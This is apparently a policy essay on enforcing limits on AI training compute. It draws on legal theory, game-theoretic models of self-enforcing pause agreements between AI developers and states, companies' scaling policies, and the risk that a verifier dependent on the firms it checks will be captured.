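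A legislature could avoid some of the vagueness by negotiating separate terms with each developer, an attractive option when only a handful of firms train models of this size. Pistor and Xu call this "single-case-law". It can be more complete than a general law, but it is more exposed to pressure from interest groups. American states once created companies by passing a special bill for each one. Amid growing allegations of corruption, many states adopted general laws instead, and Delaware banned special incorporation in its constitution in 1897.

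### A text that nobody can breach

Drafters can also word a rule so loosely that no conduct would violate it. The White House accord is not a law, but its wording shows how this happens. Its signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the accord's four layers of control. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, whose writer led a team at CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, says that any government lawyer would immediately strike both words from a CFIUS agreement because they are unfalsifiable. By law, the conditions that CFIUS negotiates with companies must be effective, verifiable, and capable of being monitored and enforced. The accord uses "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards.

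A company that said it believes it should hire an external auditor would not break its word by never hiring one, since it could still believe that it should. The notification duty is better drafted, because a firm either sends the letter or doesn't. But the duty would have the same defect if the law asked firms to notify when they "believe" that a run "should" count as significant.

### When a procedure passes for compliance

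Even if a rule can be breached, firms might be able to satisfy it with paperwork. Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, developed this argument from the history of employment discrimination, most fully in her book *Working Law* (2016). The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but said little about what an employer had to do to comply. Employers responded by creating anti-discrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Some of these worked and some were mostly for show. Personnel managers and lawyers spread them from firm to firm until they looked like the normal way to obey the law. Judges then began to accept them as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. Edelman and several colleagues examined about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such measures without asking whether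 they worked.

Edelman assumes that the law is ambiguous, that organisations want to look lawful at low cost, and that officials learn what compliance looks like from the organisations they judge. The argument doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. A compliance officer may sincerely believe in the procedure she designed, and a judge may think it reasonable to look for that procedure when the underlying conduct is hard to assess.

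Training compute is very hard for an outsider to assess, but a regulator that cannot measure a run can still ask whether the firm has a written method for estimating FLOP, an officer who signs the estimate, and a committee that reviews it. Edelman's theory suggests that firms will put these in place quickly and that the regulator will gradually accept them as compliance. Our firm with the run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have a signed estimate of 9 × 10^24 on file, produced by an approved method that leaves out the text written by the older model. If the run were ever discovered, the firm would point to the file. Several existing commitments already focus mostly on procedure, including the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires and all four layers of the White House accord.

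Two findings would count against this view. The first is that a regulator has repeatedly penalised firms with excellent procedures because an independent measurement contradicted their figures. The second is that, when checked against independent measurements, firms with elaborate procedures report much more accurately than firms without them, which would mean the procedures improve reporting. The second is plausible, because a firm without a method for adding up its compute cannot report it correctly even if it wants to.

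### Why an official would act

The three theories so far mostly leave out officials' own motives. Kaushik Basu (2018) makes them central in *The Republic of Beliefs*, a lecture on his book of the same name. Officials have aims of their own, and will enforce a law only if doing so is their best choice given what they expect everyone else to do. Basu starts from the traditional economic account, in which a law that bans mining changes a mine owner's profits by adding a possible fine, but officials have to collect that fine. In an essay for ThePrint, *Why so many Indian laws look good on paper but languish*, he complains that economists treated police officers, tax officers and judges as robots who do whatever the law says.

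Basu illustrates this with a three-player game, recast here with two firms, which can each keep or break a rule, and an official, who can be strict or lax. A strict official fines any firm that breaks the rule. The table gives the firms' payoffs first and then the official's.

| Firms' choices | Lax official | Strict official |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the rule | 7, 7; official 0 | 7, 7; official 1 |
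| One breaks it | breaker 8, other 1; official 2 | breaker 6, other 1; official 1 |
| Both break it | 2, 2; official 2 | 0, 0; official 1 |

Whatever the other firm does, each firm does better by keeping the rule if the official is strict (a payoff of 7 instead of 6, or 1 instead of 0) and by breaking it if the official is lax (8 instead of 7, or 2 instead of 1). The official does better by being strict if both firms keep the rule, and by being lax if either breaks it.

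The game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Either both firms keep the rule and the official is strict, or both firms break it and the official is lax. A statute does not change the payoffs, so it can help only by changing which outcome people expect. More generally, Mailath and colleagues state formally that passing a law does not change the set of possible equilibria if people care only about physical outcomes and the law gives them no new information.

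Under the notification duty, the outcome with lax officials seems more likely. An official who suspects an unreported run would have to open a case against a powerful company without evidence. She would need her superiors to support her and a court to order the firm to hand over its records. Each of them might act if they expected the others to, but if they all expect the firm's silence to go unchallenged, the safest choice for each is to leave it alone. The good outcome may not even be possible, because a strict official in Basu's game fines the firm that broke the rule, and this official does not know which firm that is.

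Basu's view has some experimental support. In *Republic of Beliefs*, Dasgupta and Radoniqi (2021) manipulated participants' beliefs about the legal environment and concluded that merely introducing an anti-corruption law is not enough to produce the desired equilibrium.

It would count against Basu's theory if officials regularly enforced a compute rule even though doing so hurt their careers and they expected no one to support them. It would also count against the theory if firms changed their conduct after a law passed, although surveys showed no change in anyone's expectations about enforcement or about other people's conduct. A weakness of the theory is that, after the fact, a theorist can describe almost any pattern of behaviour as an equilibrium by choosing suitable payoffs, as the payoffs in the table were chosen to produce two equilibria. To use the theory to predict how a compute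 law will work, someone would have to say in advance what the officials stand to gain and lose.

### Four responses to a larger fine

The theories support the same pessimistic conclusion but imply different remedies. Suppose a legislature raises the maximum fine for failing to notify from $10 million to $1 billion. Becker would expect this to help if there is any real chance of conviction. Pistor and Xu would expect a firm to argue that the disputed 2 × 10^24 FLOP never counted, and to spend far more on that argument with up to $1 billion at stake. On Edelman's account, the firm would also expand its compliance department, which would make it look even more law-abiding. Basu would question whether an official reluctant to seek $10 million from the firm would be more willing to seek $1 billion.

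Becker's remedy is to raise either the penalty or the rate of detection. A bigger fine does nothing when detection is impossible, so the notification case mainly requires detection. Detection costs money, though better technology can make it cheaper.

Pistor and Xu would give a regulator power to revise the counting rules and to inspect firms before any harm occurs. *Law Enforcement Under Incomplete Law*, their 2002 companion paper, acknowledges that enforcement on the regulator's own initiative may prevent harm better but incurs high costs. Edelman's argument also applies, because the power to revise the rules gives firms a new opportunity to promote their own methods. A regulator that has to write counting rules for a new training technique will probably begin by asking the firms how they count.

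The remedy that fits Edelman's theory is to have compliance defined outside the industry and in terms of results. If an independent measurement exists, a firm would comply when its reported figure is within, say, 10% of that measurement, and it could not defend a larger gap by pointing to its procedures.

Basu could object that all of these remedies are more ink on paper, because someone still has to impose the fine, carry out the inspection and insist on the outside measurement. Pistor and Xu are especially open to this objection, because they explicitly assume that legislatures, courts and regulators all seek the welfare of society. They describe regulatory capture as important but secondary to the incompleteness of law. Basu's approach favours rules that firms and officials would each choose to follow once they expected everyone else to, but such a rule may be much weaker than the one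 the legislature wanted.

For the notification duty, detection seems to come first. Without it, the regulator has nothing to fine, no occasion to revise its counting rules, nothing to compare with the firm's procedures, and no reason to become stricter. But detection would not be enough, since the Connecticut law failed even though everyone could see the shops selling contraceptives.

### Law that works without punishment

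The main reply is that people obey many laws that hardly anyone enforces. Richard McAdams, a legal scholar, argues that law can change behaviour by coordinating expectations and providing information. In the University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, he explains that drivers obey a one-way street sign because they expect others to obey it, and ignoring it could cause a head-on collision. A smoking ban can also reveal that lawmakers think smoke is harmful or that the public disapproves of smoking. Non-smokers may then be more willing to complain, and smokers may give way more readily because they expect complaints.

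McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, tested the idea of coordination with a game in which two players each choose to be aggressive or to yield. Each prefers to be aggressive while the other yields, but both do worst if both are aggressive. A third-party message pointing to one of the two stable outcomes made that outcome more common, even when the players knew a random mechanical process had picked the message. The effect was stronger when the message came from a person, but only if they had earned the role on merit. The message carried no threat, so coordination alone can evidently influence people whose interests conflict.

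McAdams and Nadler limit this result to situations with more than one stable outcome. Someone who does best by being aggressive regardless of what the other side does has no reason to coordinate, and McAdams says that sanctions or legitimacy (the sense that a law deserves obedience) are necessary for such people. The same is true of a firm that gains from a secret run whatever its rivals do. Other firms might hold back if they were confident that their rivals were holding back too, and a law could help them settle on restraint. But they would need to see what their rivals were doing, and a firm that passes 10^25 FLOP without telling anyone is much harder to notice than a driver going the wrong way down a one-way street.

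Norms have a similar difficulty. In *The origin, development, and regulation of norms*, McAdams traces them to people's desire for esteem, which others can easily withdraw. He argues that law can strengthen a norm by expressing it and weaken one by protecting privacy. Trade secrecy protects a firm's logs much as privacy protects a person's home, and outsiders cannot think less of a firm for a breach they don't know about. Guilt can work without detection, but it works on individuals, and an executive under pressure from competitors may not feel much of it.

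Scholars also disagree about how much law in general achieves by these means. Nadler (2017) contrasts McAdams with Frederick Schauer, who argues in *The Force of Law* that when law makes a difference, it almost always does so through coercion. Rasmusen, reviewing both men's books, finds that coercion seems to dominate, although a considerable portion of law coordinates or informs people.

McAdams's reply still applies to part of the notification case. Many firms will want to comply, and a statute gives them a common date, a common number and an address to write to. If the statute also specifies whether to count text written by an older model, honest firms will probably follow it. This would reduce the errors from vagueness that concern Pistor and Xu.

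Outsiders cannot see a breach, but a number of the firm's engineers will probably know about the run, since by the arithmetic given earlier, one of this size keeps 10,000 chips busy for about a month. Nadler argues that law works expressively by shaping the values of groups more than those of isolated individuals, and an AI developer's staff are a group whose members care what their colleagues think of them. Once notification is a legal duty, an engineer can ask whether someone has sent the letter as an ordinary question about compliance. That could restrain a firm whose leaders are careless or undecided. It would do much less against leaders who have decided to hide a run, because they can tell the staff that the total came to 9 × 10^24, and few engineers see enough of the firm's computing to know otherwise.

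## The case that only self-enforcing agreements hold

Leaders willing to hide a training run from a regulator might still hold back if a competitor would find out and drop its own restraint in response. Theorists of self-enforcing agreements think that only this kind of self-interest makes such limits last, whatever the statute or treaty provides. (In Basu's theory of law, officials likewise enforce a rule only when it suits them.) Such a limit needs no court or regulator, but each party must value the others' restraint and be able to tell when it has stopped.

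### Each party as its own judge

*A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) gives the standard definition. Each party decides alone whether to continue, and stops if and only if its immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. No outsider decides whether anyone has broken the agreement, assesses damages or imposes a penalty.

*A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 1987) opens with Machiavelli's advice that a prudent ruler should not keep faith when it is against his interest. Under a self-enforcing agreement, a party that discovers a violation can only end the agreement, and nobody rules on whether the violation was deliberate or accidental.

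Suppose two AI developers each agree to use no more than 15% of their compute for capabilities research, and neither can sue the other. If one discovers that the other is using 25%, it can resume unrestricted research. The only penalty for a breach is therefore losing the other firm's future restraint, so a firm that doesn't much value that restraint has little to lose.

The parties must also be unsure when the agreement will end. If both know it expires in December, neither has anything to lose by breaking it that month. Each expects the other to break it then, so neither has anything to lose by breaking it in November either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

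### How much temptation an agreement can withstand

A simple model gives the exact condition for an agreement to enforce itself. Each period of mutual restraint is worth *c* to each of two firms, and an unrestricted race is worth zero. A firm that secretly breaches the limit gains an extra *g* per period until the other firm finds out. The other firm detects the breach with probability *p* in each period, and detection ends cooperation for good. Firms value a payoff one period away at a fraction *d* of the same payoff today.

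A firm that always keeps the limit gets

c + dc + d²c + … = c/(1 − d).

A firm that breaches gets c + g now and, with probability 1 − p, is in the same position next period. If *V* is the value of breaching,

V = c + g + d(1 − p)V, so V = (c + g)/(1 − d(1 − p)).

Keeping the limit is at least as good as breaching it when the first value is no smaller than the second, which simplifies to

g ≤ p·d·c/(1 − d).

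The right-hand side is the value of all future restraint, dc/(1 − d), multiplied by the chance of losing it. With c = 1 and d = 0.9, future restraint is worth 9. The agreement can therefore withstand a temptation of up to 9 per period if detection is certain, but only 2.25 if the chance of detection is 25%.

Patience matters as much as detection. At *d* = 0.5, the limit on *g* is only 1, even with certain detection. Because *d* also covers the chance that the agreement ends for an unrelated reason, such as a new competitor that never joined it, *d* can be low even if executives are not short-sighted.

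The verifier determines *p*, so its dependence on the firm matters here too. Dean and Larsen's sample of 30 projects has a 79% chance of including a mislabelled one when a twentieth of the compute is mislabelled. With the numbers above, the agreement could then withstand a temptation *g* of up to about 7.1. If the verifier lacks the expertise to read research code and recognises only a third of the mislabelled projects it sees, its chance of detecting the breach falls to about 40% and the limit on *g* to 3.6.

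### What false alarms cost

A verifier can also report a breach that did not happen. It might mistake a safety experiment for capabilities work, or a firm's accidental double-counting of a cluster for a violation. If the other firm believes the report, it ends the agreement with a partner that kept its word.

Let *q* be the chance of a false alarm in each period when a firm is complying, and let *p* be the chance of any alarm when it is in breach. An honest firm now gets only c/(1 − d(1 − q)), because the agreement may collapse anyway. The condition becomes

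g ≤ d(p − q)c/(1 − d(1 − q)).

With c = 1, d = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the limit on *g* is 4.5 when there are no false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 5% per period lowers it to about 2.8, because honesty gives a firm less protection and because it can expect less future cooperation.

A verifier may therefore do worse if it accuses firms on weaker evidence. If doing so raised *p* from 50% to 70% but also raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 15%, the limit on *g* would fall to 2.1.

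The firms could agree on a milder response, such as suspending the limit for five periods and then returning to it. In the example with 5% false alarms, this raises the value of the agreement to an honest firm from 6.9 to 8.4, but the largest gain from cheating, *g*, that the agreement can deter drops from 2.8 to 1.4. Firms can use harsh responses if they trust their verifier. Otherwise, they must choose between weak deterrence and frequent collapse. A verifier that relies on firms' own records is likely to miss cheating and raise false alarms, since false records lower *p* and careless ones raise *q*.

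### Why wide participation may achieve little

The two-firm model leaves out everyone who never signed. The economist Scott Barrett addresses that problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), which uses two models of environmental treaties that no third party can enforce. In the first, countries choose whether to sign, and the treaty's terms depend on who does. The second is an infinitely repeated game in which a threat counts only if the parties would not agree to drop it when the time came to carry it out. In both models, when many countries share the resource, a treaty can do little to improve on what would happen if the countries didn't cooperate.

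A text from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization works through a version of the first model. Ten identical countries decide how much pollution to cut. Each cut benefits all ten, but the country that makes it bears the whole cost. Their total net benefit is 38,000 without a treaty and 200,000 with full cooperation. A treaty is stable only if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join, and in this example the stable treaty has three members. A fourth country would get a net benefit of 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out. The stable treaty raises the total to 57,200, which achieves about 12% of the possible improvement.

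Other assumptions about costs and benefits produce treaties that anywhere from no country to every country will join. Barrett found, however, that when many countries share the problem, a large number will sign only if full cooperation would be hardly better than none. This is because the punishment for leaving is weak. If one of a hundred members leaves, the others lose little, and it is in their interest to cut their own efforts only slightly in response. Many signatories may therefore be a sign that a treaty requires almost nothing of them.

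This is less discouraging for compute limits than for climate treaties, because few developers train the most advanced models. In the FAO example, if only two or three countries share the problem, all of them sign. If five share it, the stable treaty still has three members, but by the same formula it achieves 45% of the possible improvement.

Three developers that stop short of a dangerous system may achieve very little if a fourth builds it, whereas three countries that cut their emissions do some good even if seven others carry on as before. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies on this point. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up,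 and that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years.

They therefore propose that the two countries lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitors those above 10^22. They expect security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure to attract most other states, and would use economic sanctions where those were not enough. Sanctions are one way around Barrett's result, because they punish outsiders without relaxing the treaty. But Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, cautions that trade restrictions strong enough to matter may lack credibility and legitimacy. A country that imposes them also loses trade, so carrying out the threat has to be in its own interest.

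### Gan's model of a pause

The most detailed application of these ideas to AI is *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan models two rival countries that agree to stop advancing their AI capabilities for 36 months while continuing safety research, and asks how long the agreement can last if compute keeps growing during the pause.

One country leads and the other is six months behind. Learning from the leader accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress, and its own research accounts for the rest. Learning slows as the gap closes, so a follower that secretly broke the pause on the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. Because installed compute doubles every six months, a follower that waited a year before cheating would have more chips and need only 8.6 months, and one that waited two years would need 5.7.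 The visible gap between the countries does not change, but the leader's time to respond, which Gan calls the response window, shrinks the longer the pause lasts.

The payoffs come from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each country and control over the future is worth 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. For mutual restraint, this gives

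0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

By the same method, an open race is worth 1.0 to each country, a breakout that the rival does not answer in time is worth 3.2, and waiting while the rival advances is worth 0.6.

A country that cheats and is caught within the response window ends up in the race, with a payoff of 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to reach that chance. Findings arrive at random, at an average rate that the countries pay for in advance. With the initial 12-month window, they need a rate of 0.032 findings per month for a country in breach, and each country pays 27 times that figure, or 0.86.

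Each country gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from cooperating, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring. At month 24 the necessary monitoring would cost 1.8. Both countries could still deter a breach, but each would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The cost of the necessary monitoring equals the gain from cooperating when the window is 6.89 months long, and the follower's window shrinks to that length at month 18.9.

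Gan then changes the inputs:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, the end of the model's range |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| A country needs two months to restart development | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
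| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

In the second row, the pause remaining after month 31.8 is shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up. The leader restarts on schedule before a breakout could succeed, so the game no longer applies after that date, and the agreement does not break down then.

Matched safety research makes cooperation safer. Gan's simulation suggests that it cuts the risk during a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying that cut to the assumed 10% risk raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6, which weakens the temptation to cheat and makes monitoring more valuable.

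In the model, doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the first day. If half of a dependent verifier's inspections produce no findings because the firms it inspects control the records, it needs twice as many inspections for the same number of findings, which has the same effect as doubling the cost.

In the model, a country that cheated under the minimum level of monitoring would still succeed 68% of the time. To reduce that to 10% at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Minimum monitoring may suit governments that calculate as Gan assumes, but it gives little protection against one that misjudges its interests.

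### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan says the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. He chose the national values, the catastrophe risks and the monitoring cost himself, and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. He assumes that the follower has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader, however much compute has grown. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and he fitted the rate of learning to match them.

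The results depend heavily on how risky a race is. In Gan's underlying scenario, a race leads to catastrophe 80% of the time, twice the risk in the main example. A country that discovered a breakout would then rather wait than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible. Cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1, after safety research has made a race more survivable, until month 10.4. If full-speed development is much safer, with a 25% chance of catastrophe, cooperation is worth less and lasts only until month 0.1.

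The argument also depends on what a breakout means. Gan assumes that a leader loses its position once the follower overtakes it. But in his simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months and then restarts still reaches the final capability level first, at month 39.6. The breakout is therefore worth its 3.2 only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it before either side reaches that level.

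The model also leaves out false findings. Including them would probably make cooperation harder to sustain, as the simpler calculation above suggests. The monitoring cost covers resources but not the secrets that inspections might expose. The game deals with one round of decisions at a time, and Gan thinks repeated renewals could make agreement easier. Even where cooperation can be sustained, mutual racing is also an equilibrium, so two countries may still race because each expects the other to.

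The direction of the results seems more reliable than the specific estimates in months. If chips keep accumulating during a pause, a detection time that was short enough at the start will eventually be too long. In Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. Its verifiers would probably have to become faster or cheaper over those five years to keep the agreement as stable as it was at the start.

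### Agreements between firms and between states

No court can compel states to comply with an agreement. A country can take another to the International Court of Justice, but according to the FAO text, no one can make the accused appear or bear a punishment. An agreement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing. Two firms in the same country could in principle ask their government to enforce a limit they had agreed on, though antitrust law may prevent such an agreement.

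The United States and China can also watch each other more closely than competing firms can, because both have intelligence services. Scher and colleagues' draft gives special support to verification that the two countries carry out independently. A firm mostly sees what its competitors publish or release. Without a verifier that both firms trust, the chance of detecting hidden research may be very low, and that verifier will usually need access that the firms grant.

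An agreement between states also depends on firms, because they do most of the computing. A Chinese or American company might exceed the limit without its government's knowledge. The other government would see a breach and have to guess whether it was deliberate, because no third party could settle the question. Each state therefore needs a reliable verifier at home, partly to avoid being blamed for what its firms conceal.

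Firms evidently think about restraint this way. According to the Axios report *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing development. The signatories acknowledged that competitive pressure prevents any one company from slowing down alone.

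The companies' own safety policies are stronger evidence because they state what a company will do. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared in April 2025.

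Anthropic moved in the same direction in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next capability level. In the revised policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, likewise said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

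People disagree about how much the revision changed. An Anthropic insider who had pushed for it wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the policy replied that the old text read as an unconditional promise and that making it conditional was a massive change. Either way, a promise to pause regardless of what competitors did proved hard to sustain, as Telser's rule would suggest for a firm that gains nothing from holding back alone.

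These policies still fall short of a self-enforcing agreement. They concern safeguards more than quantities of compute, and neither company has received a promise in return. OpenAI's policy applies only when a competitor publicly releases a model, so it offers no response to one that secretly trains a model and keeps it for internal research. The response is also mild, since OpenAI says only that it "may" adjust and that it would keep its safeguards at a more protective level. A company that wanted to drop an expensive promise for ordinary commercial reasons could give the same explanation, so the policies are better evidence of how firms describe their strategic situation than of how they would act in it.

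### A lead that ends the game

The threat to end cooperation deters cheating only if the cheater would still have something to fear from its rival afterwards. Critics object that a developer far enough ahead in AI may have nothing to fear. It could use its systems to build better ones, or a state could use them to disarm its opponent, and the other side would rejoin the race too late.

The simple model can include this. Suppose that each period of undetected breach brings a 10% chance of a decisive lead. With c = 1, d = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the agreement is worth 10 to an honest firm. Without the chance of a lead, it holds if the immediate gain from a breach, *g*, is at most 4.5. If a decisive lead is worth 50, that limit falls to 2.7. If the lead is worth 110, the limit is zero, and a firm would cheat even if the breach brought no immediate gain.

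Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the main reply. Their report is about proposed devices that would let AI chips prove how they have been used, and it includes a model of two states in which the first to defect may win outright. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and treat losing the race as worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. Cooperation is stable if

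(value of winning) × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (first defector's chance of winning) < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, defecting benefits a state only if its chance of winning is at least 74%. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection would make a chance that high very unlikely, because the other side could respond before the defector had built much of a lead. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%.

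The reply holds only if states don't value winning much more than keeping what they have. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states that value resources roughly linearly would value winning 2 to 10 times as much. At 5 times, with the same 10% risk, a 23% chance of winning would make defection worthwhile. They also concede that states would probably prefer defeat by other humans to destruction by AI, which makes racing somewhat more attractive than their model implies.

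The speed of detection matters much more when a breach can produce a decisive lead. In an ordinary repeated game, a verifier that finds a breach after two years can still trigger a punishment that lasts for decades. When a lead can end the game, even an accurate finding is useless if it comes after the lead. This favours measurements that a verifier can read continuously over audits that depend on a firm's periodic reports.

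### Breaches that both sides tolerate

A self-enforcing agreement also lets the parties decide what counts as a breach, and they might both prefer to overlook one. Suppose each of two firms gets 1 per period from real restraint, 0 from an open race, and 1.3 if both quietly exceed the cap while the public believes they are complying. A firm that discovers its competitor's extra research then has good reason to say nothing and do the same. The arrangement satisfies Telser's definition, even though the firms are only pretending to keep to the cap.

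Gan's model excludes this possibility, because both countries get 2.5 from mutual restraint and only 1.0 when both advance. Of that 1.5 difference, 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved development costs. Firms might see it differently, because a company bears only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe and may expect revenue from development to more than cover the cost.

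One reply is that firms would find it hard to keep tolerating each other's violations. They care about their relative position, so each would want to be sure the other wasn't exceeding the cap by more than it was. They would have to monitor this without the official verifier. A firm that fell behind would have a motive to expose the arrangement, though it would also have to explain its own records.

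Tolerance can also begin after an honest agreement has failed. Ending cooperation for good hurts the innocent party as well as the violator, so both may prefer to forgive the breach and start again. If they expect this in advance, the threat of ending cooperation won't deter a breach. Barrett's repeated game allows only punishments that the parties would not want to cancel, which is one reason its results are pessimistic. Aarne and Petrie suggest that after a small breach, the violator could accept more intrusive inspections for a time. This might meet Barrett's condition, because the innocent party would gain information from the inspections and have no reason to waive them.

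None of this helps when both firms are content with the breach. Enforcing the limit then requires another party that loses from the breach and can detect it, such as a competitor that kept to the cap, a rival state or a public verifier. A competitor or rival state has its own reasons to object, but a public verifier must be given reasons, and it may rely for its data and fees on the same two firms that would like it to stay quiet.

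## The case that a dependent verifier will be captured

A verifier that gets its facts, access and income from the companies it checks may come to settle doubtful cases in their favor without being asked. Scholars call this regulatory capture. A captured verifier could do more harm than no verifier, because rival firms and foreign governments would rely on its certificates when deciding whether to keep up their own restraint.

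### What counts as capture

Suppose a firm under a 15% cap on capabilities research reports exactly 15%, and the verifier accepts the firm's labels for its experiments. A neutral expert who saw everything would put the figure at 20%, because staff labelled many mixed experiments as safety work.

The auditor was captured if it accepted the labels because the firm had used the auditor's dependence to shift the auditor's judgement. It is bribery if the firm paid the auditor to sign, and incompetence if the auditor couldn't read research code. An incompetent auditor would probably make some mistakes against the firm too. If the auditor examined the best evidence available and found the firm's reasons convincing, as any neutral expert with the same file would have, its deference was justified, even if the answer later turns out to be wrong.

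The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a standard for proving capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). They define capture as a process by which regulation is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Someone who alleges capture therefore has to state what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute. The accuser must then show that policy moved away from it, and that the industry wanted the move and did something that could plausibly have caused it. The five-point gap in the example shows only that the verifier made an error.

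Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which reduces the benefit of regulation without eliminating it. A verifier that treats 20% as 15% but would stop a firm at 40% is at most weakly captured.

### From Stigler to information capture

The modern theory of regulatory capture began with the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). According to Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Stigler concluded that industries generally obtain the regulation they live under, and that it mainly serves their interests. An industry gains a lot from a rule that keeps out competitors, while the cost is spread over so many people that few find it worth fighting. The industry can also openly offer politicians votes and money. Dickinson expects the largest technology companies to shape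 AI rules this way, and prefers to rely on general law, such as liability for harm.

Under Stigler's theory, capture need not weaken a limit, because the leading AI developers might welcome a strict compute cap that stopped newcomers from catching up. But his theory is mainly about how an industry obtains the rules it wants, whereas a dependent verifier may misapply a well-written rule.

Wendy Wagner, a legal scholar, described a process closer to verification in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). American agencies must consider the comments they receive on proposed rules, and nothing requires those comments to be brief. A well-funded company can submit more technical material than an agency can process or a public-interest group can answer. The company gains control over the decision because everyone else runs out of time or money. This can happen without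 corruption, even if every document is accurate.

An AI developer could do the same to a compute auditor by handing over complete logs of several million jobs along with its own summary. The auditor would have all the data but would in practice work from the summary.

### How each form of dependence could steer a verifier

A firm that supplies the verifier's data can mislead it by choosing what to include, even if every project description the auditor reads is true. If one project in twenty is mislabelled, an auditor who draws Dean and Larsen's 30 projects has a 79% chance of catching at least one. If the firm can keep four-fifths of its mislabelled projects off the list the auditor draws from, that chance drops to about 27%.

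A firm that controls access can influence which evaluators keep working. Suppose a firm starts with five strict and five lenient evaluators, and each year renews its agreements with 90% of the lenient ones but only 60% of the strict ones. After three years, strict evaluators would make up about 23% of those remaining, even though none had changed their standards. Evaluators who noticed the pattern might also soften their reports to keep their access.

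Reliance on the firm's expertise captures a verifier more slowly. An auditor who learns from the firm's engineers how to tell a safety test from a capabilities experiment will probably adopt their idea of where the line is. This mechanism is the hardest to fit to Carpenter and Moss's standard because the engineers may not intend to steer anyone, though the resulting figures could be just as wrong as if they did.

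An evaluator has an obvious reason to please a firm that pays it. Even if the evaluator refuses the firm's money, its staff may still want jobs there. An auditor who hopes to work at the firm next year has a reason to avoid a bitter dispute with it over labels.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Several of these mechanisms appear in the official investigations of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, faulty data from a single sensor caused a flight-control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but under a long-standing programme it authorised employees on Boeing's payroll to do much of the checking on its behalf.

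In its final report, published in September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had withheld a simulator test in which a company pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds. The committee also described several occasions on which the authorised employees failed to tell the FAA about safety concerns. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

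The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently assess how Boeing proposed to certify it.

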